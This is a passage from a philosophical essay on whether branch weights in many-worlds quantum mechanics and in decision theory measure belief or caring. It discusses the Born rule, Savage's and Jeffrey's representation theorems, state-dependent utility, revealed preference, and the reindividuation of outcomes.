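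Greaves and Myrvold's agent learns from observed frequencies, which Dawid and Thebault (2014) think is an important difference from Deutsch and Wallace. Deutsch and Wallace argue that rationality alone requires an Everettian to use the Born rule. If an outcome kept occurring 70 per cent of the time when the rule gave it 0.9, their argument would still require her to bet at 0.9. Dawid and Thebault conclude that this approach is not empirically viable. They argue that either people can learn the weights from frequencies, which makes Deutsch and Wallace's proof redundant, or they can't, and the proof conflicts with how we normally learn about chances. Greaves and Myrvold avoid this objection because they let the agent learn from the frequencies.

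Deutsch and Wallace's defenders could answer that their Everettian need not be certain of the theory, and that a long run of sevens out of ten should make her doubt it. Alice in our example would doubt it, but she would be relying on Greaves's rule that a low-weight result counts against a theory. A proof about how to bet if the theory is true does not supply that rule.

### Copies and stronger feelings

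In *One world versus many*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2013) tests Greaves and Myrvold's method on invented multiverses. In one, advanced beings simulate a universe on a computer. The simulated universe contains a machine with a red button and a tape. Whenever somebody presses the button, the beings delete that universe and start successors that differ only in having a new 0 or a new 1 on the tape. The inhabitants know roughly how this works. They are sure that the 0-branch and the 1-branch have fixed weights, and they try to discover those weights by pressing the button and counting the 0s and 1s.

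In the simplest version, each press produces one successor of each kind, and the branches have no weights. After 100 presses there is a branch for every possible sequence of 100 digits. People who see 70 zeros conclude that 0 has a weight of about 0.7, and people who see 20 zeros conclude that it has a weight of about 0.2. Everyone who infers a weight this way is wrong, because there are none. Each group knows that the other exists, but by the weights it has inferred, branches with frequencies like its own have most of the importance, so it thinks the method has worked in the branches that matter most.

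We might blame the dogmatism of the people in the multiverse, because people in a single lawless universe who were equally sure that the digits had fixed chances would also find such chances. Kent grants that it is hard to say exactly what mistake the people in the single universe would be making. He thinks the people in the multiverse make a different one, because they dismiss observations that somebody actually made, while people in a single universe ignore only what never happened.

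In another version, the beings write a number in the sky of each new universe. The numbers add up to one, as weights should, but they have no other significance, and there is no reason to care about them or learn from them. Kent infers that Everettians have to explain why the number quantum mechanics attaches to each branch matters, not just point out that it exists.

His two remaining examples are the most damaging to the caring interpretation, because in both the number does matter. In the first, each press produces three identical successors with a 0 and one with a 1. The inhabitants can't detect the extra copies. If all the simulations matter equally, the inhabitants have reason to care three times as much about the result 0. After 100 presses, about 98 per cent of the simulations have between 65 and 85 zeros. Most inhabitants who count their zeros will therefore infer a weight near three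 quarters, which is correct.

In Kent's other example, each press produces only one successor of each kind, but everyone in the 0-universe has feelings three times as intense as before, without noticing the change. People therefore again have reason to care three times as much about the result 0. But after 100 presses, fewer than one in 500 of the simulations has between 65 and 85 zeros, and nearly everyone infers a weight near one half. The few who infer three quarters have the right caring measure, and they can truthfully say that the method succeeds on branches with about 98 per cent of the importance.

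Kent concludes that a branch weight could measure importance in two ways. It could be a caring measure, which gives us a reason to care more about people on some branches. Or it could be what he calls an explanatory counting measure, which gives us a reason to think we are more likely to be on some branches than on others. To test a theory, we need an explanatory measure. In the multiverse with stronger feelings, people have a caring measure without a corresponding explanatory one, so we can't infer an explanatory measure from a caring one.

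Greaves could answer that stronger feelings change how good or bad a result is, not the weight of its branch. Kent anticipates this, and replies that we can always redescribe a difference in the importance of branches as a difference in utilities. If so, an Everettian who wants to count branch weights but not intensity of feeling as evidence needs a reason that doesn't come from how much anybody cares. Kent doesn't think the Everettian can add that reason to the theory as a postulate. He compares this to announcing that only people who agree with you matter for testing your theory, and then reporting that they have confirmed it.

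### The worst-off successor

Kent also doubts that rationality requires Alice to care about branches in proportion to their weights. He draws on the philosopher Huw Price's argument that people with many real futures can have reasons for choices that would look strange if they had only one. Suppose Alice has two options. The first gives her a result worth 10 on a branch of weight 0.9 and −20 on a branch of weight 0.1, and the second gives her a result worth 5 on both. The weighted totals are 9 − 2 = 7 and 5, so by Greaves's principle she should take the first option.

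But she might give priority to the successor who does worst and take the second. If there were going to be only one result, we could tell her that the −20 would probably never happen, but on Everett's theory somebody will certainly suffer it. Parents often give the most help to the child who needs it most, and Alice may feel the same about her successors. Kent describes several other policies. An elitist, for example, wants her best possible successor to do as well as possible and cares little about the rest.

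These policies break the axioms that Greaves and Myrvold use, but Kent thinks it dogmatic to call them irrational when each has a coherent motive. This affects the argument about evidence, because Greaves claims only that *if* the weights guide rational action in the usual way, they can guide belief too. Someone who always favours her worst-off successor uses the weights only to break ties, so she has no degree of concern of 0.9 to put in the table.

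Kent says that if an Everettian treated concern in proportion to branch weight as one reasonable attitude among several, it would be a mystery why experiments led us to the Born rule in particular. People with other attitudes might also draw incompatible conclusions from the same data.

### A dartboard with no one throwing

Adlam and Barandes argue that no version of the many-worlds theory can account for the Born rule. Adlam had criticised the theory on similar grounds in 2014. Their central example is a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. There is a 43 per cent probability of red only once somebody draws a marble without regard to colour. In the many-worlds theory, nothing corresponds to this draw, because every result occurs and nothing selects one as the real one.

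Adlam and Barandes apply this to arguments like Deutsch and Wallace's, which begin with principles of rational choice. The natural reason to follow such a principle is that it makes us more likely to succeed, but an Everettian can't give that reason before she has explained what "likely" means. Some branches will contain people who always do the opposite of what seems sensible and succeed anyway. They call these people "Costanza agents", after a character in the television comedy *Seinfeld*, and point out that we can't dismiss them as improbable without assuming what we set out to prove.

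Betting arguments have the same problem. The bookmaker was supposed to take money from Alice on every branch, but on a few branches he will change his mind and tear up the tickets. In an ordinary universe we would ignore this because it is unlikely, but under many-worlds it certainly happens, and we can ignore it only if we already know that branches of tiny weight don't count. This only partly affects Greaves, since she never relied on Alice actually losing money. Her argument from accuracy doesn't involve a bookmaker, but it still averages over the branches by weight.

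Adlam and Barandes also argue that an Everettian can't simply project past frequencies into the future. Suppose Alice has seen E1 in 90 of 100 measurements. For every possible sequence of the next 100 results, she will have a successor who sees it, and that would be true whatever she had seen so far. Greaves can answer that most of the weight lies on branches where E1 keeps turning up about nine times in ten, but that leaves open why weight should affect what Alice expects.

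They consider simply adding a rule that people should believe as the Born rule directs, but object that two scientists could then add conflicting rules and no experiment would decide between them. This resembles Kokotajlo's worry, even though the scientists no longer choose their weights to suit the results. Suppose a second theory has the same branches as Everett's but exchanges the weights, giving 0.1 to E1 and 0.9 to E2. By Greaves's rule, E1 favours Everett's weights nine to one, and E2 favours the exchanged weights by the same ratio. Any single observer can therefore test the two theories against each other. But if the universe branches, both results occur, and after a long series of measurements each theory will have strong support on branches that together carry nearly all the weight it assigns. Someone outside the universe who could see every branch would learn nothing from this about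 which weights to use.

### Which branch am I on?

Everettians can avoid much of this by denying that the weights measure only concern. Saunders (2016), in *Chance in the Everett interpretation*, says that a theory of chance must explain how chance relates to statistics and degrees of belief, and why chance events seem to us as they do. He looks to the branching structure for the physical basis of chance. He and Wallace have also argued that Alice can correctly say, before a measurement, that she is uncertain which result she will see. On their account, "I" refers to a whole life along one branch, and several such lives share the same beginning. Adlam and Barandes reply that this would make sense of her uncertainty but would not show that she should be 90 per cent confident of anything.

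Others start from the moment after the measurement, when Alice hasn't yet looked. She may know everything about the universe as a whole and still not know which of its branches she is on. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. Treating all the branches as equally likely would contradict the Born rule, because it would give each result a probability of one half if each occurs on one branch. It would also require a definite number of branches, which decoherence doesn't provide.

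Sebens and Carroll (2018) argue that Alice's probabilities should follow the Born rule instead, as *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* reports. They assume that her beliefs about her own instrument shouldn't depend on events elsewhere in the universe. Suppose the spin-up branch has a weight of 2/3 and the spin-down branch a weight of 1/3. A distant event could split the spin-up branch into two equal parts, leaving three branches with a weight of 1/3 each. If branches of equal weight deserve equal confidence, Alice should then be 2/3 confident that she is on one of the two spin-up branches. Since the distant event didn't affect her instrument, she should have been 2/3 confident of spin up before it happened too. Counting branches violates the assumption, because the distant event would raise her confidence in spin up from 1/2 to 2/3.

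If this argument works, Alice has a reason to use the weights that doesn't depend on caring more about some successors than others. Adlam and Barandes object to its use of symmetry. A dartboard looks the same however we rotate it, but we can infer from this where a dart is likely to land only if people throw without favouring one side. Everett's theory has the symmetry but nothing that corresponds to the throw, so Adlam and Barandes see no reason why the symmetry should guide Alice's beliefs.

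Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) defend a principle of self-locating indifference for cosmology in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*. An observer should make predictions as if she were chosen at random from all the observers in the theory's possible universes who have the same beliefs as she does about themselves and their surroundings. In their example, a theory gives a probability of 1/3 to a universe containing one such observer, who is about to have a heart attack, and 2/3 to a universe containing two, one of whom is about to have a heart attack. On average there are 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 observers, of whom 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1 = 1 will have a heart attack, so each observer should assign a 60 per cent probability to having one.

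Azhar and colleagues argue that, if the theory is true, this policy gives the highest expected share of observers who predict correctly. This partly answers Adlam and Barandes, who extend their criticism to cosmology and say a rule for belief should serve some goal. Having as many observers as possible predict correctly is such a goal, and it doesn't require anyone to have drawn a marble. This goal also differs from Greaves's, which is to be accurate on the branches one cares about most.

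But it doesn't yet give Everettians an alternative to her rule. Azhar and colleagues describe observers in classical terms and set aside the problem of choosing a measure when there are infinitely many observers. To apply their principle to Alice, we would need to know how many successors she has on each branch. If she has one successor for each result, the principle gives E1 a probability of one half, whatever its weight.

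The principle gives clear answers in Kent's examples. If the beings make three copies with a 0 and one with a 1, someone who has pressed the button but not yet looked at the tape should give a 0 a probability of three quarters. If they make one of each and strengthen the feelings of those who get a 0, she should give it a probability of one half, even though she has as much reason as in the first case to care three times as much about a 0 as about a 1. An Everettian who wants evidence to test her theory has to explain why a branch's greater weight is more like extra copies than like stronger feelings.

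## Can choices show whether an agent doubts a world or cares little about it?

People in Kent's multiverse with extra copies should hold different beliefs from people in his multiverse with stronger feelings, but both groups should make the same bets. An onlooker who saw only the bets could not tell which multiverse they lived in. Similarly, someone who turns down an everyday bet on rain may doubt that it will rain, or may have little use for the money if it does.

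### How Savage gets a probability from preferences

Savage wanted to work out what people believe from what they prefer. Suppose a woman can choose between a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it stays dry. If she prefers the rain ticket, Savage concludes that she thinks rain is likelier. To measure how likely she thinks rain is, he can compare bets on rain with bets on coin tosses. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely outcomes. If she prefers betting on rain to betting on any 511 of them, but prefers betting on any 513 of them to betting on rain, her probability for rain is very close to one half.

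A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the six axioms of Savage's theorem. She must rank all possible acts consistently, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. When two acts have the same outcome in some states, she must ignore those states in choosing between them. She must prefer some outcomes to others, and there must be events as improbable as a particular long sequence of coin tosses.

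The other two axioms, P3 and P4, are meant to keep the value of a prize separate from the state in which she receives it. P3 requires that if she prefers one outcome to another, she still prefers it given any event that she doesn't rule out. Someone who prefers lemonade in hot weather and cocoa in cold weather violates P3. P4 requires that if she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would choose the same event for any other prize. She violates P4 if she would rather be promised ice cream for a dry day than for a wet one, but soup for a wet day than for a dry one.

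Savage proved that if an agent satisfies all six axioms, exactly one probability function describes her preferences when combined with a utility function that does not depend on the state. Her choices also determine that utility function, except for its zero and unit.

### Ann and Beth

The proof doesn't establish whether her real utilities depend on the state. Under P3 and P4, she cannot rank outcomes differently on wet days, or value some of them more relative to others than she does on dry days. But she could value everything less on wet days, by the same proportion, and still satisfy both axioms.

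Suppose Ann gives rain a probability of 0.5 and has the utilities in the umbrella table. Beth gives rain a probability of 0.8, and her utilities are 0.625 times Ann's on wet days and 2.5 times Ann's on dry days.

| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Without umbrella | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 0 = 5 |
| With umbrella | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 | 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 3.75 = 6 |

Both take the umbrella, and they would agree on every other choice too. If p(s) is Ann's probability for a state and q(s) is Beth's, then

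p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] × u(x)

The fraction in brackets is Beth's multiplier, which is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for rain and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for dry. We could give Beth any other nonzero probabilities and find multipliers to compensate. Kokotajlo's walker used the same arithmetic when she offset her strange theory of the weather by caring more about dry worlds.

A dollar is the same amount of money in any weather, but that doesn't make Ann's description the right one. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) supports this with an example in the style of Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, who proposed paying people in two currencies. Suppose a franc buys one dollar on dry days and two dollars on wet days. A woman who is indifferent between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it doesn't should also be indifferent between one franc if it rains and two francs if it doesn't.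 If we assume that a dollar is always worth the same to her, her probability of rain is a half. If we assume this of a franc, it is two thirds. Both assumptions fit Savage's axioms, and we can't tell from her choices which one to make.

*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni, 2008) therefore calls it "untestable" whether Savage's probabilities are a person's actual beliefs, even if she has beliefs with exact probabilities and obeys every axiom.

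A third woman, Carol, follows Dai's and Garrabrant's proposal. She thinks the wet and dry worlds are all real, assigns them no probabilities, and cares equally about what happens in each group. She has Ann's utilities, so she makes the same choices as Ann and Beth.

### After the barometer

Ann and Beth start with different probabilities of rain, so we might expect them to choose differently once they learn something. Suppose they have the barometer from the earlier example, which falls before 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. When it falls, Ann's probability of rain rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and Beth's from 0.8 to about 0.94.

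| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer falling, without umbrella | 2 | 1.47 |
| Barometer falling, with umbrella | 6 | 4.41 |
| Barometer steady, without umbrella | 8 | 12.5 |
| Barometer steady, with umbrella | 6 | 9.375 |

Both take the umbrella when the barometer is falling and leave it when the barometer is steady. Beth's totals are about 0.74 times Ann's when it is falling and 1.56 times Ann's when it is steady, so both women rank the options the same way. The same is true for any observation if the women agree on how likely it is in each state. Bayes's rule then multiplies the weight of each state by the same likelihood for both women, and Beth's multipliers still cancel the difference between the women's starting probabilities.

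Fining them for inaccurate forecasts doesn't reveal their beliefs either. Suppose each woman forecasts the chance of rain before she looks at the barometer, and we fine her in proportion to the squared error. Beth believes that the chance of rain is 0.8, but a fine hurts her four times as much on a dry day as on a rainy one. She minimises 0.8 × 0.625 × (1 − r)² + 0.2 × 2.5 × r², where r is her forecast. Ann minimises the same sum, so both announce 0.5. We could learn what Beth believes only by trusting what she told us when nothing depended on her answer.

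### Jeffrey's transformations

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey did without Savage's division into acts, states and outcomes. A person has beliefs and desires about propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take the umbrella", which philosophers commonly identify with sets of worlds. The desirability of a proposition A is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true:

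Des(A) = Σ Des(Aᵢ) × P(Aᵢ | A)

This theory includes preferences about things nobody can choose. Once they have their umbrellas, Ann doesn't mind whether it rains, but Beth hopes for a dry day, which is worth 15 to her instead of 3.75. We can therefore tell Ann from Beth by Jeffrey's preferences, although these now include hopes as well as choices. We still can't tell Ann from Carol, because caring about a world isn't the same as hoping for it, and Carol can hope for exactly what Ann hopes for.

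Jeffrey's theory also allows a change that Savage's doesn't. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that preferences satisfying Jeffrey's axioms have a probability function and a desirability function, but usually more than one pair. Vladimir Nesov rediscovered something similar in 2009. Abram Demski explains it in *Probability is real and value is complex* with a diagram that he credits to Garrabrant. For each proposition, we plot its probability P along one axis and Q, its probability times its desirability, along the other. Its desirability is then Q / P, the slope of the line from the origin to its point. If we rotate or stretch the whole diagram without reflecting it, the slopes keep their order as long as every probability stays positive. In symbols, with ad − bc greater than zero,

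P′(A) = P(A) × [c × Des(A) + d]

Des′(A) = [a × Des(A) + b] / [c × Des(A) + d]

Suppose Ann thinks she is as likely to take the umbrella as to leave it, whatever the weather. We can multiply each world's probability by its desirability plus 2, then divide the results by 7.5 so that they add up to one. We also replace each desirability D with 12D / (D + 2).

| | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
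|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, no umbrella | 0.25 | 10 | 0.40 | 10 |
| Dry, umbrella | 0.25 | 6 | 0.27 | 9 |
| Wet, no umbrella | 0.25 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Wet, umbrella | 0.25 | 6 | 0.27 | 9 |

Taking the umbrella is now worth 9, and leaving it is worth (0.40 × 10 + 0.07 × 0) / 0.47, or about 8.6, so Ann still takes it. But her probability of rain has fallen from a half to a third, and leaving the umbrella has become evidence that the day will be dry. Demski found the same oddity in an example about a traveller, whose choice of path became evidence about which world he was in. He accepts this as a consequence of Jeffrey's axioms, and thinks it is "cheating" to rule it out with axioms like Savage's.

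Jeffrey's transformations allow much less freedom than Beth's multipliers. The factor applied to a proposition's probability depends only on its desirability, so equally desirable propositions keep their relative probabilities. The two rows with an umbrella were equally probable before the transformation and still are after it. If someone found worlds equally desirable with or without an orbiting teapot, she could not use this method to move weight to the worlds with one.

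The extra freedom disappears if there is no limit to how good or bad things can be. In the example, anything worse than −2 would get a negative probability. Any positive value of c gives a negative probability to sufficiently bad things, and any negative value does so to sufficiently good ones. If both kinds exist, c must be zero, and we can change only the zero point and unit of desirability. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, notes for a talk in Jeffrey's honour, calls the usual result "weird" uniqueness, as opposed to "classic" uniqueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other ways to get a single probability function. James Joyce adds axioms about which propositions a person considers more probable, and Richard Bradley adds preferences about conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, I will get wet".

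### What an onlooker may conclude

Garrabrant's behaviour can neither refute nor establish his claim that his weights measure how much he cares about each world, because someone who thought simple worlds were more probable would prepare for the same sunrise. If he argued that his weights must measure caring because they guide his choices as caring would, the other person could argue in the same way that the weights are probabilities.

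Critics of the caring interpretation therefore can't use ordinary choices as neutral evidence of what people believe. Anyone who infers from Ann's choices that she gives rain a probability of 0.5 has already assumed that rain doesn't change how much things are worth to her.

One of Demski's readers points out that financial traders work with this mixture every day. They price contracts with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which give more weight to events in which people need money more. If a crash has a 1 per cent probability and a dollar is worth twice as much in a crash as it is otherwise, the crash's risk-neutral probability is about 2 per cent. We can't work out from the price alone how likely buyers think a crash is and how much they would need the money in one.

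### Asking what she would prefer

We might tell Ann and Beth apart by asking them to imagine being certain that the chance of rain is a half. Ann would be indifferent between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it doesn't. Beth would value the second four times as much as the first, because 0.5 × 2.5 is four times 0.5 × 0.625.

This works if they answer honestly and would value money in the imagined case as they do now. But their answers are verbal reports, and Baccelli notes that economists who accept only choices as evidence exclude such reports. We could try to make the case real by persuading both women that the chance is a half, but then we would need to know that they believed us.

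Kokotajlo's question about an objective measure was a test of this kind. Garrabrant would let such a measure replace his own weights. If he learned that a simple world and a complicated one had equal objective weight, he would therefore treat them equally, as Ann treats wet and dry days when she supposes that they are equally likely. By this test, his weights behave like probabilities. He could object that the discovery would change what he cares about, so his answer doesn't reveal his present concerns. He may be right, but the same objection could be made to any hypothetical question about values.

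### Must a dollar be worth the same in every state?

Ann's description would be the right one if rationality required people to value the same outcome equally in every state. A defender of this requirement can say that if rain affects what a dollar is worth, we have described the outcome too coarsely, and that we should distinguish "a dollar on a wet day" from "a dollar on a dry day" and give each a fixed value.

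However, Savage's theorem uses preferences among all assignments of outcomes to states. The woman would therefore have to rank an act that gives her "a dollar on a wet day" if the day is dry. The philosopher John Broome calls the assumption that she can do so the Rectangular Field Assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the more detail we put into outcomes to make P3 plausible, the more of these impossible acts we need. The difficulty is worse when the outcomes are whole worlds, since nobody can get "a happy life in a simple world" in a complicated one.

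The requirement also seems too strict. A seriously ill man may have less use for money than when he was well, and it isn't irrational for him to buy insurance with that in mind. Karni designed his theory partly for medical and insurance decisions of this kind. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler offer a reason from economic theory for selecting one of the many probability functions that fit the same choices. But even if economists have a good reason to adopt a function, that doesn't show that it describes what the man believes.

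Applied to worlds, the requirement would mean caring equally about the same life, whichever world it is lived in. Kutta and Kokotajlo find this attractive as a moral principle. But making it a condition of rationality would make Garrabrant's concern for simple worlds irrational by definition.

### If she could change the weather

The choice of whether to pay for a lower chance of rain does distinguish Ann from Beth. Suppose both have umbrellas, and a company offers to seed the clouds elsewhere, which would raise the chance of a dry day here from 0.2 to 0.3. Ann will pay nothing, because her walk is worth 6 whether or not it rains. Beth will pay, because the change gains her 0.1 × (15 − 3.75), or about 1.1 units.

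The economist Jacques Drèze developed this idea in 1961 and concluded that we can define a person's probability for an event precisely only when she chooses it herself. Baccelli proves that such influence is enough if the person can vary the probabilities in sufficiently many independent ways, influencing the event doesn't itself make her worse off, and the multipliers don't change from act to act. Karni applies a related method to people who choose a diet and an insurance policy after seeing a blood test. He looks for a policy that compensates them exactly for whatever state of health results. Under that policy, the test result shouldn't affect how strongly they prefer one diet to another, so their choices can reveal which policy it is. He warns that an insurer who assumes the wrong probabilities may offer a policy that customers accept but that gives them the wrong incentives.

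Baccelli also shows that people who don't maximise expected utility can reveal their weights without influencing anything. For example, a cautious woman might think the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7, and judge each act by whichever probability in that range is worst for it. She uses 0.3 for a ticket that pays if it rains and 0.7 for one that pays if it stays dry. Because her weights change with the act, a single set of multipliers can't imitate them. But Baccelli cautions that these weights may mix her beliefs with her dislike of uncertainty. If she thought all the worlds were real, the weights could also express a wish to protect whoever does worst.

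Neither method helps much with Garrabrant, because he maximises expected utility and the worlds he considers are beyond anyone's influence. People may be able to seed clouds, but nobody can make a world's laws simpler or bring a mathematically possible world into existence.

### Belief as a state of mind

Ann and Beth differ if belief is a real state of mind and not just a number in a description of choices. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two descriptions can predict the same preferences but differ psychologically by attributing different degrees of confidence. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran questions the orthodox view that preferences are fundamental and that we derive probabilities from them.

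We could then look for evidence of confidence that doesn't come from bets. *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* discusses a long tradition, including de Finetti, that derives degrees of confidence from judgments about which of two things someone is more confident in. For example, we can ask Beth whether she is more confident that it will rain or that a ball drawn from an urn with 65 red balls out of 100 will be red. She should say rain, and Ann should say red. Carol might say that she has no degrees of confidence about which worlds are real, because she thinks they all are, and that she just cares about them all equally.

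Their answers could be wrong, since people misjudge their confidence and may also misjudge what they care about, as Kokotajlo suspected Garrabrant had. But on this view there is a fact for them to be wrong about, so the caring interpretation becomes a claim about people's minds that could be true of Carol and false of Ann. Garrabrant can't easily accept this for everyday expectations, because he holds that expecting orderly things is the same as preparing for them.

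Someone who is indifferent between all outcomes is a harder case for Garrabrant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how Savage could define such a person's beliefs, since no bet would interest her. She might still look at a falling barometer and think that rain is likely. If her probabilities were only degrees of concern, it is hard to see what that thought would be. Garrabrant could say that her probabilities are the weights she would use if she cared about something, but then he too would be relying on a hypothetical preference.

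## Does a preference over whole world-histories rule out any behaviour?

If the walker wore the thin hat, an onlooker who knew her utilities could tell that she hadn't chosen her best option, because no weights on dry and wet worlds would make the thin hat best. But this assumes that his table lists everything she cares about. If her utilities can depend on whole world-histories, she may prefer the histories in which she wears the thin hat.

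### A utility function for any policy

A world's history includes whatever the agent does in it, so we can write a utility function that depends on nothing else. Let π be the policy the agent actually follows, however odd. For any history h, let

U(h) = 1 if the agent does what π prescribes throughout h, and U(h) = 0 if it ever does anything else

An agent that follows π gets a history worth 1 in every world. If its weights c(w) add up to 1, the value of following π is Σ_w c(w) × 1 = 1. No history is worth more than 1, so no policy can have a higher value, and π is optimal.

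The proof works for every policy and every set of weights. Kokotajlo complained that people could adjust their weights to fit how they act, but the proof doesn't require any adjustment. A constant utility function would also make π optimal, but it would make every other policy optimal too. U is more selective, because any policy that departs from π in a situation with nonzero weight is worth less than 1.

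In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah gives a version that awards one point for each step at which the agent follows its policy. A reader pointed out a flaw. Suppose a machine could run for 100 steps, but its policy is to switch itself off at the third, which earns it 3 points. If it stays on at the third step instead, and its policy from then on is to keep working, it earns 2 points before the lapse and 97 after, so it scores higher by breaking its policy than by following it. Judging each history as a whole avoids this, because a history with even one lapse earns nothing.

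The observer has to know the agent's policy π before he can write U down, so he can't learn anything new from U about what she will do. If he guesses a utility function beforehand, her first action can prove him wrong. But no action can disprove the claim that she maximises some utility function over histories.

### Two trips to the shop

Economists have a theory of choice that observations can contradict. If a shopper picks one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, they call the first "revealed preferred" to the second, as Encyclopedia.pub's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* explains. They can then check whether any utility function is consistent with all her purchases.

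By Afriat's theorem (1967), a continuous and increasing utility function, under which more is always better, can account for a consumer's purchases if and only if they contain no cycle of revealed preferences with a strict step. A step is strict if the rejected basket was cheaper than the chosen one. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states the theorem in this form.

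Suppose a man buys tea and coffee on two days.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a packet of tea | $1 | $2 |
| Price of a packet of coffee | $2 | $1 |
| What he buys | 1 tea, 2 coffees ($5) | 2 teas, 1 coffee ($5) |
| What he could have bought | 2 teas, 1 coffee ($4) | 1 tea, 2 coffees ($4) |

On Monday he could have bought two teas and a coffee and spent the remaining dollar on a third tea. He chose one tea and two coffees instead, so he liked them at least as much as that larger basket. If more is always better, he must therefore prefer one tea and two coffees to two teas and one coffee. By the same reasoning, his purchase on Tuesday shows the opposite preference. No increasing utility function can represent both preferences.

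The test depends on the assumption that more is better. Without it, we could say that the man is indifferent between all baskets, and he would pass whatever he bought.

The theorem also says that cycles like this are the only way to fail. Suppose he had bought three teas and one coffee on Monday, and one tea and three coffees on Tuesday. Each basket costs $5 on the day he buys it and $7 on the other day, so he never turns down one basket he could afford to buy the other. We can construct a utility function for him by scoring every basket at the lower of its Monday and Tuesday prices. Both of his baskets score 5. Nothing else he could have bought for $5 on either day scores more, because its lower price is at most $5.

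The man who failed the test passes it if his goods are dated, so that tea on Monday and tea on Tuesday count as different goods. His first purchase then reveals a preference only among Monday baskets, and his second only among Tuesday baskets. No basket appears in both choices, so there is no cycle. He may want two coffees for each tea on Monday and two teas for each coffee on Tuesday, in which case he bought the best basket he could afford each time. The value he puts on coffee would then depend on the day, as the value Beth put on everything depended on the weather.

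He might have a good reason for this, such as friends who visit every Monday and drink coffee. We could test his explanation the following Monday. If the prices have switched and he buys two teas and one coffee when one tea and two coffees would be cheaper, his choices form a cycle again. But if he values "coffee on 5 October 2026", no later purchase can conflict with that one. If we date every purchase this way, nobody can fail Afriat's test.

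### When do two outcomes differ?

John Broome noticed that unlimited redescription threatens even transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. His preferences are circular, yet they make sense. We can make them transitive by splitting "home" into two outcomes. Maurice then likes staying at home without being a coward best, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward.

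Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, who invests in shares and wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of peculiar feelings about which company he is comparing with which. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's preferences are as transitive as Maurice's. We can split the options in any circle of preferences this way, so transitivity would no longer rule anything out.

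Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice plausibly makes staying at home worse, so Maurice can count staying at home out of cowardice as a separate outcome. Herb can't distinguish outcomes by the name of the other company, because it doesn't affect his return. The man at the shop could cite his coffee-drinking friends, but not just the date. Broome also offers a version that lets people divide outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes when the difference gives no reason for a preference.

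Both versions are about what people may prefer. Broome uses them to argue against what he calls moderate Humeanism, the view that any preference is rational if it is consistent with the person's other preferences. He argues that without a rule for distinguishing outcomes, consistency rules out no preferences, and that with such a rule, some preferences are irrational in themselves. Either way, moderate Humeans have to give up their view.

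Filipović objects that Broome's rule is hard to apply. Suppose Maurice chooses mountaineering over home, this time because at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly after turning down the real ones. If feeling silly justifies splitting "home" into two outcomes, it is hard to see why Herb's feelings about Fiat don't justify a split too. To decide, we need to know whether the feeling makes staying at home worse, but to know that, we need to know whether Maurice can rationally tell the two outcomes apart. Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required only for some kinds of decision.

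The philosopher James Dreier tried to avoid relying on values by asking whether Maurice would prefer home, as it is when the alternative is Rome, to mountaineering. Nobody could actually give Maurice this choice. If he would prefer home, Dreier thinks, he really does care what the alternative is, and his preferences are rational. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies with the example of a woman whose preferences form the same circle for another reason. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and she likes Rome even more. But if she went to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she would be homesick, so she stays. She may well answer no to Dreier's question, although her preferences seem as sensible as Maurice's.

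If we applied Broome's rule to worlds, we would have no reason to care more about people in solar systems with an orbiting teapot, since the teapot doesn't seem to make anybody's life better or worse. This is the result Kokotajlo wanted. But Kutta and Kokotajlo could also argue that the length of a world's program doesn't make anybody's life better or worse, so it gives us no reason to care more about the people in that world. Garrabrant would disagree, and we can't use the rule to judge his weights until we have decided whether he is right.

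### Fruit, manners and complete descriptions

The economist Amartya Sen (1993) raised a broader doubt about consistency. In an example that Mamou retells, a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will keep the one you leave. You take a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But when offered the two apples, you politely take the small one. Your choices form a circle, although there is nothing wrong with them.

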